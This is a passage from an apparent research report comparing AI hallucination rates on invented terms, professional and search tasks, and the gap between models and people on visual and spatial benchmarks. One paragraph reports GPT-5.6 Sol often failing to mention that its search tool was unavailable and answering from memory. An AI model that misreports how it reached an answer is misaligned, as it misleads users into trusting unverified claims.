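The questions in AA-Omniscience are about real things, but a user may also ask about something that doesn't exist, after misremembering a name or misreading a document. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested such cases with more than 60,000 invented terms and names. They made terms by blending pieces of real words and swapping the result into a real phrase, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made names by joining a common pattern to an unrelated phrase, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human", an imaginary conference. They kept only the inventions that never appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text.

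Any information a model gives about an invented term is a hallucination, so the test needs no answer key. The hallucination rate is the share of questions on which the model didn't abstain. Six small open models wrongly accepted the term 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. Models that can recognise an invented term will often define it anyway if the question implies that it exists.

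A model's hallucination rate on one kind of question is a poor guide to its rate on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, hallucinated on only 2.8% of questions about whether an invented term existed, but on 35.0% of questions about what one meant. Averaged over four kinds of question, its rate was about 14% for terms and 32% for names. On AA-Omniscience, its rate was 88%, which may be higher partly because a missing fact about a familiar subject is harder to notice than an unfamiliar name.

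Jung and Gonen tested no frontier model from 2026, so their results can't show whether the recent gains extend to invented terms. Questions that contain a false assumption are a closer test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports an honesty rate on such questions of 80.0% for that model, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in 2025, but not guessing at missing facts evidently did not make it good at challenging false assumptions. *Honesty & Hallucinations* also reports a test in 12 languages, based on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and was unsure about 55.2%, so it also held back from guessing in languages other than English.

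Counting abstentions can also make models look more reliable than they are. Jung and Gonen examined 64 responses in which a model declined to describe an invented term. In 11 of them, the model then added something false about a related subject. For example, a model might correctly say that it doesn't know a disease and then make up a fact about a similar one.

### Long answers, documents and professional work

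Each AA-Omniscience question has one answer, such as a date or a number, while a report or a legal memo contains dozens of claims. OpenAI's test on flagged conversations handles this more realistically by counting a response as a hallucination if it contains any factual error. Astra improved on this test, which doesn't separate long answers from short ones.

Scoring rules can encourage padding in long answers, much as they encourage guessing in short ones. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, grades answers against criteria written by doctors, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. To offset this, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. Astra scored 64.7 after this adjustment and Sol 60.5. This is some evidence of better medical answers, but the score combines accuracy with completeness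 and other qualities, and the length penalty doesn't distinguish false sentences from unnecessary true ones.

The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA deals with the problem more directly. Its 120 tasks, from 24 areas of legal practice, require a model to read case documents and prepare work such as a memo or a deposition summary. In the version that Artificial Analysis used in September 2026, one AI judge graded the work criterion by criterion, so a memo could meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact. The next version checks the work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this kind of penalty for wrong claims, and here it covers errors about documents that the model has been given. A failing score won't by itself show that the model hallucinated, because the work may have failed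 on another criterion.

Training a model on professional texts does not reliably reduce hallucination. In Jung and Gonen's tests, a medical version of Google's Gemma hallucinated on 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. But a medical version of the open model Mistral did worse than the original (76% against 67%), and so did a legal version (90% against 64%). These models are small and much weaker than those a hospital or law firm would probably use today, but the results show that a model can learn a field's vocabulary without learning to recognise what it doesn't know. Specialised training may even make a false definition sound more plausible.

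### What search can and can't fix

Giving a model a search engine changes the task from remembering a fact to finding it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. That is far above any model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but the two tests use different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much search helps.

On Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks, the error rate fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro by 55% on questions answered with search and by 35% on questions answered from memory. These figures compare two different models, so they don't measure the effect of turning search on for the same model. No model in the comparison reached 70% across the full set of FACTS benchmarks, which also includes questions about images.

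Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots with invented terms, probably because a search with no results is a strong hint that the term doesn't exist. They did not measure the effect, and they expect several problems to remain. A rare but real term may produce a few results that the model then misinterprets. In languages with less material online, a search may miss things that exist, so the model abstains when it could have answered. Some hospitals and security agencies can't let a model send queries to the web, and errors there may be especially harmful.

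Knowledge stored in a model's parameters still matters when search is available, because the model has to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in software usually stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on the wrong results.

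Search can also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final answer mentioned this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. An answer from memory that users mistake for a search result is worse than an ordinary guess, because they have more reason to trust it.

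Restraint and search work well together if the developer has the model search whenever it would otherwise abstain. On AA-Omniscience, this would send up to 36% of Carbon's questions to the search engine and leave about 5% with an unnoticed error. With Fable, it would send at most 10% to the search engine and leave 22% with an unnoticed error. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that Claude 4.5 Haiku, which knew little, might still be useful in a system that looks up what it doesn't know.

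### Compared with whom?

Khoja and Hiscott described the Claude models of 2025 as close to human levels of hallucination. Checking that claim requires a human rate for comparable questions, and there appears to be no published one. AA-Omniscience ranks models against each other. In Jung and Gonen's study, people rated how plausible the invented terms looked, and others checked whether models had abstained, but none of them had to answer the questions. Psychologists have tested whether people claim to recognise invented terms, which is related, but ticking a box marked "familiar" is easier than making up a definition.

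The result of a human study would depend on who took part. Most adults don't know the heating value of coal coke and would probably admit it, so their hallucination rate and their accuracy might both be close to zero. Fuel engineers would get more answers right, but they would also confidently misremember some figures. Their hallucination rate could be higher or lower than Argon's 4%.

A useful comparison would give specialists the questions from their own field, forbid them to look anything up, and score them by the same rule as the models. It would report right and wrong answers separately, since either number can look good alone. Until someone runs such a study, calling hallucination "human-level" is an impression, and neither side of the debate can use it to show that the gap has closed or remains open.

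A fixed standard, such as the 5% error limit that Hendrycks and colleagues set on SimpleQA, avoids this problem. Argon and Carbon each get at most 5% of questions wrong on AA-Omniscience, a different but deliberately difficult test. They may well meet the SimpleQA standard too, and Carbon would do so while still answering most questions.

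## How far models trail people in visual and spatial reasoning

Models are easier to compare with people on visual tasks than on factual recall, because researchers have usually given people the same visual questions as the models. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) tested GPT-5 and 12 other models on eight benchmarks. The table is ordered from the smallest gap between models and people to the largest.

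| Benchmark | Main content | GPT-5 | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCognition | Basic concepts that children acquire | 84.4% | 33.9% | 87.0% |
| SITE | Sizes, relations and viewpoints | 61.9% | 0% | 67.5% |
| VSI-Bench | Places seen on video | 55.0% | 28.6% | 79.2% |
| SpatialViz-Bench | Imagined rotation, folding and movement | 51.3% | 25.1% | 82.5% |
| OmniSpatial | Mixed spatial questions | 59.9% | 25.0% | 92.6% |
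| MindCube-Tiny | Scenes seen in a few photographs | 56.3% | 32.4% | 94.6% |
| STARE | Transforming and assembling shapes | 54.6% | 34.8% | 96.5% |
| MMSI | Questions that link several images | 41.8% | 25.0% | 97.2% |

SITE's scoring formula corrects for guessing, so chance is 0%. When Cai and colleagues put all eight benchmarks on a similar scale, GPT-5 averaged 43 and people averaged 86. GPT-5 came close to people at measuring things and judging simple relations between objects, but was far behind at taking another viewpoint, reconstructing an object from limited views, and folding or assembling shapes.

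GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and even the newer results below come from models older than GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The closest evidence for the newest generation is Astra's score of 65.6% on the hard questions in HumanSightBench.

### Measuring and simple relations

On VSI-Bench, GPT-5 estimated the size of rooms and objects well. On SITE, it outscored people on questions about how objects are arranged. Cai and colleagues urge caution about this result because people scored only 67.5% on SITE overall, much lower than on most of the other tests. Many people also judge lengths poorly by eye, so matching them at measurement is a modest achievement.

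Newer results suggest that models have not mastered simple relations. In July, *Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpatialGen-Bench, a set of 470 questions from existing benchmarks, sorted into 14 tasks at four levels. GPT-5.4 did best among the models that answer in text.

| Level | Examples | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Counting, depth, size | 74.6% | 97.4% |
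| Understanding | Relations, viewpoints, layouts | 44.3% | 85.7% |
| Reasoning | Predicting a change, judging whether things fit | 56.6% | 77.9% |
| Interaction | Where to grasp, which way to go | 69.7% | 87.6% |
| **Overall** | | **61.0%** | **87.8%** |

The answers range from multiple choice to drawn routes, so the score expected from guessing varies. On the relations task, people beat the best of 31 systems by 31 points. The understanding level has only about 35 questions per task, so that gap is a rough estimate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. GPT-5's success on SITE therefore doesn't extend to every test of relations.

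Some of the 31 systems answer by drawing on the picture instead of writing. The best of these, GPT Image 2, scored 54.5%, less than GPT-5.4, but it solved 71 questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong. If a question counts as solved when either model got it right, their combined score is about 74%. Scores for written answers alone may understate what current systems can do, though even this combined score is lower than people's.

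### Seeing from another viewpoint

Models trail people most on tasks that require imagining a scene from another viewpoint. On SpatialGen-Bench, the best system trailed people by 51 points on perspective questions. On MMSI's perspective tasks in 2025, the best model trailed people by as much as 80 points after correction for guessing. In the examples that Cai and colleagues examined, GPT-5 tried to match objects between two photographs but misjudged which way the camera had turned.

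MindCube tests the same ability, and Epoch AI says frontier models are far below people on it. In Cai and colleagues' study, Grok 4 scored highest on MindCube-Tiny, at 63.6%, ahead of GPT-5.

Progress on MindCube is hard to measure because GPT-5 has three different reported scores. Khoja and Hiscott report 59.7%, Cai and colleagues 56.3%, and the benchmark's creators 47.6%. The instructions, the settings and perhaps the mix of questions differed. If these differences can move one model's score by 12 points, a gain of a few points from one model to the next may not reflect a real improvement.

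*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds a change to the scene after the model has seen it. The model gets photographs of a room and a written description of the change, then answers a question about the result. For example, if someone slides a book from under a cup, the cup moves too. The 3,862 questions come from 3D scans of real rooms, so a program can calculate the correct answers. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, compared with 25.9% for guessing and 87.2% for people.

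It scored about 67% when nothing moved, 45% when one object moved or disappeared, and 69% when the whole room rotated. Rotating a room changes every direction by the same angle, so a model may be able to apply one rule to all of them. Moving one object changes only some spatial relations, and the model has to work out which ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 weren't among the 21 models tested, and they might have done better.

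### Rotating, folding and filling in hidden parts

SpatialViz-Bench has 1,180 multiple-choice questions about rotating objects, folding them, looking inside them and following their moving parts. A program generates the questions, which Epoch AI notes reduces the risk that a model saw the answers in training. In Cai and colleagues' study, GPT-5 had the highest score of any model at 51.3%, roughly halfway between guessing and the human score of 82.5%.

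The average hides a large difference between tasks. The best score on rotating three-dimensional objects was about 46 points lower than on rotating flat ones, and GPT-5 did worse than guessing on the three-dimensional task. But a score below chance doesn't always show a lack of ability. Grok 4 got only 19.4% on the whole benchmark because some of its answers reached the length limit before it named an option and were marked wrong.

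The figures for SPACE are equally old, and the subset on which GPT-5 scored 70.8% probably leaves out navigation.

*PolyComp* (August 2026) tests newer models on 120 three-dimensional assembly puzzles, each shown in three ways. It reports scores of 50.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 39.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 27.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where guessing would get 25%. Gemini's score is within the margin of error of chance, but Sol's is above it, so at least one 2026 model can solve some of these puzzles. Sol's attempts cost an average of 95 cents each.

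Models struggle with hidden parts even in simple pictures. When GPT-5 had to count a stack of blocks, it reliably identified the visible ones but failed to infer that others must be underneath. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) provides a controlled test of this problem, in which models must count all the cubes in generated towers, including the hidden supports. Its other two tasks are finding the opposite face of an unfolded cube and counting the connected grey regions in a ten-by-ten grid.

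| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite face of an unfolded cube | 59.3% | 53.3% | 80.8% |
| Cubes in a tower | 33.3% | 18.7% | 68.8% |
| Connected regions in a grid | 28.3% | 7.3% | 64.3% |

Five faces could be opposite the highlighted one, so a guess is right about 20% of the time on the first task. The other two tasks require a number, which is harder to guess. Lin ran both models with reasoning switched off and asked for an immediate answer, while people had as long as they liked. The scores therefore probably understate what these models can do with time to reason.

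### Clocks and children's puzzles

Models have improved fastest at reading analogue clocks. The Decoder reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro led the first ClockBench results with 13.3%. Less than a year later, GPT-5.4 scored 50.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026). People score about 90%, and guessing would score almost nothing.

On an intermediate leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the standard version of the open model Qwen3-VL scored 39.4%, while the version trained to reason at length scored 14.4%. Similarly, GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. Longer reasoning alone therefore can't explain the later gains. Developers may have trained models on reading clocks, since they can generate any number of clock pictures, but the scores don't show whether they did.

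BabyVision, which Chen and colleagues released in January 2026, covers a wider range of skills, with 22 types of question. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%, while adults averaged 94.1%. Claude's score was only slightly above the roughly 10% expected from guessing, since about a third of the questions are multiple choice and the rest are open-ended.

The table shows the best result by any model on some of the question types.

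| Question type | Best model | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Following lines | 83.3% | 100% |
| Completing a logical pattern | 67.9% | 100% |
| Choosing the view from another side | 66.7% | 93.8% |
| Folding paper | 50.0% | 95.8% |
| Solving a maze | 30.0% | 95.0% |
| Finding two identical figures | 26.5% | 80.0% |
| Counting stacked blocks | 20.5% | 100% |

Models did relatively well when they could state a rule, such as "turn each shape by 90 degrees", and badly when they had to match exact contours or account for hidden blocks. Following lines was a partial exception, since Gemini 3 Pro usually did it correctly on one task. But no model got more than a third right on a similar task that involved connecting objects along tangled lines, so success on one task is weak evidence that a model can trace lines in general.

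In the smaller comparison with children, Gemini 3 Pro beat the average three-year-old and trailed six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points. Most of the other models did worse than the three-year-olds. The test had only 20 questions, so a 20-point gap amounts to four questions. Assigning any of these models a mental age would be a mistake, especially since they can also solve geometry problems far too hard for a six-year-old.

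### Puzzles that need a second look

The widest gap between models and people is on ActiveVision, the July 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues on which the best model scored 10.6%. Its 17 tasks, each with five images, fall into three groups. Some require searching the whole picture, such as counting the separate fields in an aerial photograph. Some require following a path, and others require comparing fine details in different places, such as counting the fabric patches that match a template.

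The images are designed so that a sentence or two can't summarize them. Twenty randomly scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, and a brief description would omit nearly all of them. The shapes and paths are also random, so a model can't replace them with a familiar name such as "triangle". A person or model that reasons only from an initial description will lack the details that determine the answer.

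In one task, a model must follow a tangled rope from a green "S" and list the labelled points in the order the rope passes them. Its answer counts only if the whole list is right. To make each image, a program draws a random curve that crosses itself and places labelled points along it, so the correct order is known. GPT-image-2, an image generator, then redraws the diagram as a realistic photograph with the same crossings and labels.

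A person follows the rope by eye through each crossing. All three human participants got all five of these questions right, and all six models got all five wrong. The models usually went wrong within the first step or two. Across this task and two similar ones, 18 runs with different models and reasoning settings produced no correct routes.

The strict scoring alone doesn't explain that. The shortest route had six steps, and a model that took each step correctly 90% of the time would complete it about half the time. The models must have been much less reliable than that at each step.

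The models made different errors on the other tasks. When counting, they missed a larger share of objects as the number grew. When comparing two nearly identical panels, they tended to report no difference. GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off missed 73% of the real differences and reported false ones in 21% of identical panels. At medium reasoning effort and above, it never reported a difference, so it missed every real one and made no false reports.

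More reasoning helped very little overall. GPT-5.5 got two questions right with no reasoning and nine at its highest reasoning setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per answer. It also got two right when Zhang and colleagues left out the image, so without reasoning, having the image didn't improve its score. Claude Fable 5 got three right (3.5%), and spending 31 times as much on each question didn't improve its accuracy.

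### The same puzzles with tools

Letting models write and run their own image-analysis programs made a much bigger difference than extra reasoning. Zhang and colleagues gave each question to three coding agents:

| Agent | Correct | Average time per question | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 50.6% | 13.9 minutes | $7.63 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 37.6% | 12.5 minutes | $2.74 |
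| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 24.7% | 14.7 minutes | $4.23 |
| People, without tools | 96.1% | 34 seconds | – |

The agents did best at comparing details, where a program can crop one shape and measure it against the others. They solved between 43% and 66% of those questions. They still struggled to follow a path. Of the 25 path questions, the Codex agent solved one, the Opus agent three and the Fable agent ten. None solved any question that involved counting tangled loops.

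One of Codex's failures shows how a sound method can produce a wrong answer. The picture showed a network of beads and strands on cobblestones, and the task was to count the regions that the strands enclosed. For a connected network drawn without crossings, a formula of Leonhard Euler's gives

enclosed regions = strands − beads + 1

The network had 68 beads and 77 strands, so the answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. Codex's program confused parts of the network with the cracks between the stones and found only 56 beads and 67 strands. Codex applied the formula correctly and answered 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. The answer was still plausible because the 12 missed beads and 10 missed strands nearly cancelled out.

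### How much ActiveVision can support

Each task has only five questions, so a score of zero on one task is weak evidence that a model can't do it. The overall scores are also uncertain. Nine correct answers out of 85 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 6% to 19%, and Fable's three are compatible with about 1% to 10%. Because these ranges overlap, the test doesn't reliably rank the two models, but it does show that both are far below the people.

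The image generator could also have introduced errors by joining two strands or moving a label while redrawing a diagram, which would make the recorded answer wrong for the new picture. But the three participants scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%, so faulty images can explain only a small part of the models' failures.

The score is harder to interpret for everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that are hard to describe in words, and the same models do very well on widely used tests of charts and diagrams. A score of 10.6% doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 misreads nine out of ten ordinary pictures. The result matters most for work that depends on scanning, tracing or close comparison, such as checking the wiring in a diagram or looking for small changes between two satellite images.

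### How good are people at these tests?

Human scores range from 64% on Lin's grids to 100% on some of the BabyVision tasks. People can count the grey regions in a grid, but they lose track, overlook a corner or get bored. Lin's 30 volunteers had to answer 60 questions without drawing anything. A model that scored 64% would match their average but could still lack an ability that any of them would show if they worked patiently and could use a pencil.

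The choice of puzzles also changes the comparison. Adults counted every stack of blocks correctly in BabyVision but only 68.8% of Lin's towers. The people, puzzles and rules all differed, so a single human score for inferring hidden blocks would be misleading.

Some questions are hard for people and models alike. Both models missed 16 of the 22 questions that fewer than 70% of Lin's volunteers answered correctly, but only five of the 19 that at least 80% answered correctly. Those five are better evidence of a weakness specific to AI than the average gap is, but there are very few of them.

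The people who took the tests may also be unusual. Lin recruited whoever was available, and BabyVision's adults were all graduates. A more varied group might score lower, which would narrow the gaps. Paying people for correct answers might raise their scores and widen the gaps. Neither change would matter much to ActiveVision's 85-point gap, but either could reverse the result on SITE, where the gap is under six points.

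A fairer comparison would give people and models the same time and aids, and report the spread of human scores alongside the average. For tasks where people's mistakes are mostly careless, it could also combine several people's answers, as IntPhys 2 does. Combined answers show what human vision can achieve, but they set a higher standard than one person working alone.

### Which gaps are closing

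In the table below, a gap is "nearly closed" if the best model is within about six points of people, "closing" if a later model did much better than an earlier one on the same test, and "barely moved" if the best model has covered less than a quarter of the distance from chance to the human score. A single round of results is enough to call a gap barely moved, because earlier models can't have done much worse.

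| Gap | Ability and test | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly closed | Mixed questions on sizes, relations and viewpoints (SITE) | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| Nearly closed | Following a camera that turns on the spot (MindCube) | 93.3% | About 95% on the whole test |
| Closing | Reading clocks (ClockBench) | 50.6%, up from 13.3% | About 90% |
| Closing | Comparing and remembering shapes (part of SPACE) | 70.8%, up from 43.8% | 88.9% |
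| Barely moved | Linking several views of a scene (MMSI) | 41.8%, with chance at 25% | 97.2% |
| Barely moved | Telling possible from impossible events (IntPhys 2) | 56.4%, with chance at 50% | 92.4% |
| Barely moved | Scanning, tracing and close comparison (ActiveVision) | 10.6%, or 50.6% with tools | 96.1% |

The MMSI, IntPhys 2 and SITE scores date from 2025, so newer models may score differently. On BabyVision and SpaceCast-Bench, the best models score about halfway between guessing and human performance, but neither test has a second round of results to show how fast the gap is closing.

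## Where visual and spatial failures arise, and what repairs them

A vision-language model can fail on a picture at four points. Its vision encoder may not record where things are. The connecting layer may lose that information before it reaches the language model. The language model may receive the information but not use it, or may make a mistake later while reasoning in words. How much repair is needed depends on where the failure occurs. Later training can't restore information the encoder has discarded, but a language model that receives the information and doesn't use it may only need training to do so.

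### The same puzzles in words and in pictures

Khoja and Hiscott blame perception partly because models solve matrix puzzles better from text than from images. *AIs ranked by IQ*, from around the release of Claude 3 in March 2024, describes an early version of that experiment. Its author noticed that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about Mensa Norway's 35 matrix puzzles but misread the pictures, so the author described every puzzle in enough detail for a blind person to draw it. GPT-4 took this verbal version twice and averaged 13 correct answers, its first score high enough to convert into an IQ.

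The gap on this test may have closed since then. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) gives GPT-5.2 Pro an IQ of 135 from the images, not far below its score from text. This is weak evidence, because the test is free online and the model may have seen the puzzles in training.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In the text version, each cell is a digit that stands for a colour. The models had to answer in digits in both versions, and a single wrong cell made the whole answer incorrect.

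| Model | Text | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.8% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People got 73% right from the pictures. Models often misjudged how many rows and columns a picture contained, which made a correct answer impossible. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest one possible reason for such errors, which is that grid cells can blur together if the encoder's patches don't line up with them. Python helped o3 and o4-mini because they could use image-analysis programs to measure the grid.

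The gap between 77.1% and 5.6% exaggerates how much less o3 understood from the pictures. Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. When o3 could use Python, it stated the intended rule in about 27% of the cases where its answer to a picture was wrong. In one puzzle, it correctly proposed deleting the highest and lowest shapes but produced the wrong grid, because it had not seen the picture precisely enough to reproduce it cell by cell.

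The text scores, by contrast, overstate reasoning ability. About 28% of o3's correct answers from text came with a rule that was wrong or merely happened to fit the examples, compared with 8% for people. When a puzzle required extracting an object from a patterned background, o3 looked for the one colour missing from the first row and first column, which is easy to check in a table of digits but has nothing to do with objects.

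In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model describe each picture in a puzzle without seeing the others, so that no description could reveal the rule that connected them. A model then solved the puzzle using the pictures and the descriptions.

On Bongard-LOGO, which asks which of two groups a line drawing belongs to, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 73%. ACRE, which asks whether a group of objects will activate a board, gives clearer evidence. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, solved 22% of the puzzles alone and 34.5% with its own descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions, it solved 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o solved by itself. The weaker model could evidently do most of the reasoning once a better model had described the pictures.

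Wang and colleagues also read failed answers and attributed roughly 80% of the failures to perception. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so if a model misread a picture and would also have reasoned badly, the failure counts only as one of perception. On their third test, Mini-ARC, GPT-4o improved from 8% to 20%, but this result is harder to interpret because the published prompt refers to cells by number, so the model may have been reading digits instead of looking at pictures.

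### Enlarged puzzles and long inputs

Khoja and Hiscott's argument about enlarged puzzles depends on a December 2024 experiment by the engineer anokas, reported in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. In it, anokas duplicated every row and column of 39 grid puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved. The puzzles kept the same logic but had four times as many cells, and o1-mini solved only 8 of them.

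Chance accounts for some of the fall, because o1-mini doesn't always solve the same puzzle twice. When anokas retested 57 puzzles that the model had solved before, the model solved 39 (68%) on the first try. But chance can hardly explain a fall to 8 out of 39 (21%).

o1-mini received each grid as rows of digits, not as a picture, so the experiment doesn't show a failure of sight. anokas uses "perception" broadly, to include finding shapes in such a list. Two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart in this format, and further apart in a larger grid. A person looking at a coloured grid doesn't have to choose between reading it by row and by column. In earlier work, anokas and his collaborators had let models try puzzles column by column as well as row by row, which as much as doubled their scores.

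The answers also became longer. Suppose a model writes each cell correctly 99.6% of the time and its errors are independent. It will complete 67% of 100-cell grids without a mistake, but only 20% of 400-cell grids. A small rate of copying errors could therefore produce a drop in accuracy about as large as the observed one, even if the model understood every enlarged puzzle.

The experiment still supports part of Khoja and Hiscott's conclusion, since o1-mini had shown that it could find the rules. It suggests that better handling of long inputs and outputs would help, but gives no reason to expect that a better vision encoder would. Models were already improving at handling long inputs and outputs. By anokas' estimate, models before o3 struggled once the example grids contained more than about 512 cells, and o3 raised that threshold to perhaps 4,096.

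### Following the information through the model

In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) looked directly for where information disappears inside a model, which comparing text with images can't show. Their test shows a red and a blue set of dots on a plain grey background with grid lines. The sets have the same pattern, but a program may have shifted, rotated or resized one of them. The model has to say, for example, whether the sets line up or which way the red dots should move. The images contain no familiar objects, so the model can't guess from where a cup or a table usually stands.

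Four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 47% and 52%, close to the score expected from guessing. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 77% and 83%. Thirty people with no training scored between 84% and 94% on seven of the eight kinds of question, and 71% on the eighth.

One of the open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 89% on the spatial questions in BLINK, an existing benchmark with ordinary images. On Sophon, it answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of a rotation. The 32-billion-parameter version scored only 3.6 points higher overall, although it had to be run in compressed form.

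Gazak and colleagues used probes to find out what the models had encoded about the pictures. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a fact about a picture, such as which way the dots moved, from the vectors in one layer of a network. If the probe also succeeds on new pictures, those vectors contain the fact in some form.

Probes of the vision encoders identified the direction correctly 83% to 85% of the time. Probes of the language models just before the answer could tell left from right 80% to 86% of the time. The information was therefore still present after the encoder, the connecting layer and every layer of the language model, yet the models answered at random. When a model was wrong, the correct word was typically its second choice, which suggests that it had narrowed the answer to "left" or "right" but could not reliably choose between them.

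Light fine-tuning repaired much of this. Gazak and colleagues used a standard method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. With 1,000 examples, accuracy rose by 25 to 35 points. They then repeated the training on one part of the model at a time:

- Training only the last few layers of the language model recovered at most 17% of the gain.
- Training only the earlier layers of the language model recovered essentially all of it. Three of the four models reached between 82% and 86%, about the level of the frontier models, and Qwen reached 71%.
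- Training only the vision encoder left three of the models at their original level and raised the fourth by 6 points.

Gazak and colleagues conclude that the models already have spatial ability, but the information doesn't reach the answer in a usable form, and fine-tuning fixes the routing. The encoder results support this view, since fine-tuning hardly changed what probes could find in the encoder.

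But a probe learns from labelled examples too, so its success shows only that the information is present, not that the model could already use it. Gazak and colleagues also gave models the dots' coordinates as text, which raised LLaVA-NeXT's score from 41% to 85% on one kind of direction question. That shows only that the model can compare numbers, since, as they acknowledge, the calculation in Sophon is trivial once the coordinates are known. They cite a study of scatter plots by Tartaglini and colleagues in which supplying the exact coordinates made some answers worse.

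Rotation fits the routing account less well. Probes of the encoders identified shifts and changes of size almost perfectly, but rotations only 57% to 78% of the time, so some of the information about rotation is probably missing from the encoders' output or hard to extract from it. When Gazak and colleagues trained Qwen only on 1,000 rotation examples, it remained at chance on rotation and got worse at shifts.

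Frontier models have similar trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% on rotation when it described the picture before answering. Across the test, its descriptions were correct 84% of the time, but its final answer contradicted the description in a third of cases. Reasoning in words can therefore fail even after a model has described the picture correctly.

### Does the repair carry over to other tasks?

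If fine-tuning had connected a general sense of space to the model's answers, the improvement should extend to other spatial questions. It did so only in part. Gazak and colleagues tried several kinds of change:

| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images (BLINK), Qwen | Up 4.4 points to 93.2%, then falling with more training |
| Ordinary images (BLINK), LLaVA-NeXT | Down 7 points |
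| Dots in unfamiliar colours | 11 to 30 points lower than with the training colours, in three models |
| From circular to square grids | Gains of 22 to 50 points |
| From square to circular grids | No gain for Qwen, modest gains for LLaVA |

A circular grid marks positions by angle and distance from the centre. Training Qwen on square grids alone lowered its accuracy on one kind of circular-grid question from 51% to 26%, because it kept answering with words such as "left" that didn't apply to circular grids. The models had apparently learned some real geometry, but also to connect certain patterns with certain words. Changing the shape or number of the dots hardly affected most of their answers, so they hadn't simply memorised how the pictures looked.

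The amount of training also mattered. Qwen did best on BLINK after 1,000 Sophon examples and got worse at 5,000 and 10,000, while its Sophon score kept rising until 5,000. Simply generating more puzzles of one kind is therefore a poor way to improve general spatial reasoning. The jigsaw models' failure on larger grids supports the same conclusion.

The success of training on circular grids is more encouraging, because it suggests that the choice of examples can make a repair work on a wider range of tasks. A developer could mix many kinds of puzzles, colours and viewpoints in one training set. To test the result convincingly, the developer would leave whole types of task out of training, not just individual pictures, and check whether the model improved on those too.

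Reinforcement learning, which added a few points in the MindCube experiment, is another way to use such data. It can also reduce contradictions in a model's reasoning. Gazak and colleagues cite *Faithful GRPO*, in which Kancheti and colleagues found that a model's description and answer disagreed about 26% of the time, and used reinforcement learning to reduce the problem. This might help a model that describes an image correctly and then answers wrongly, but it doesn't help when the description is wrong.

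### Changing the encoder

Sophon suggests that the main fault lies after the encoder, at least for shifts and changes of size. *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite idea, that current encoders are a major part of the problem. Many models use CLIP, an encoder that learned to match whole images with captions, which it can do well without recording exactly where each object is.

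The researchers built versions of LLaVA-1.5 with four different encoders and kept the language model and training procedure the same. SigLIP is a close relative of CLIP, SigLIP2 adds training objectives, and AIMv2 learns to generate images and captions piece by piece. They also tested each encoder with separate row and column numbers for the patches. The table shows accuracy on two of their seven benchmarks.

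| Encoder | Relations between objects | With row and column | Counting | With row and column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
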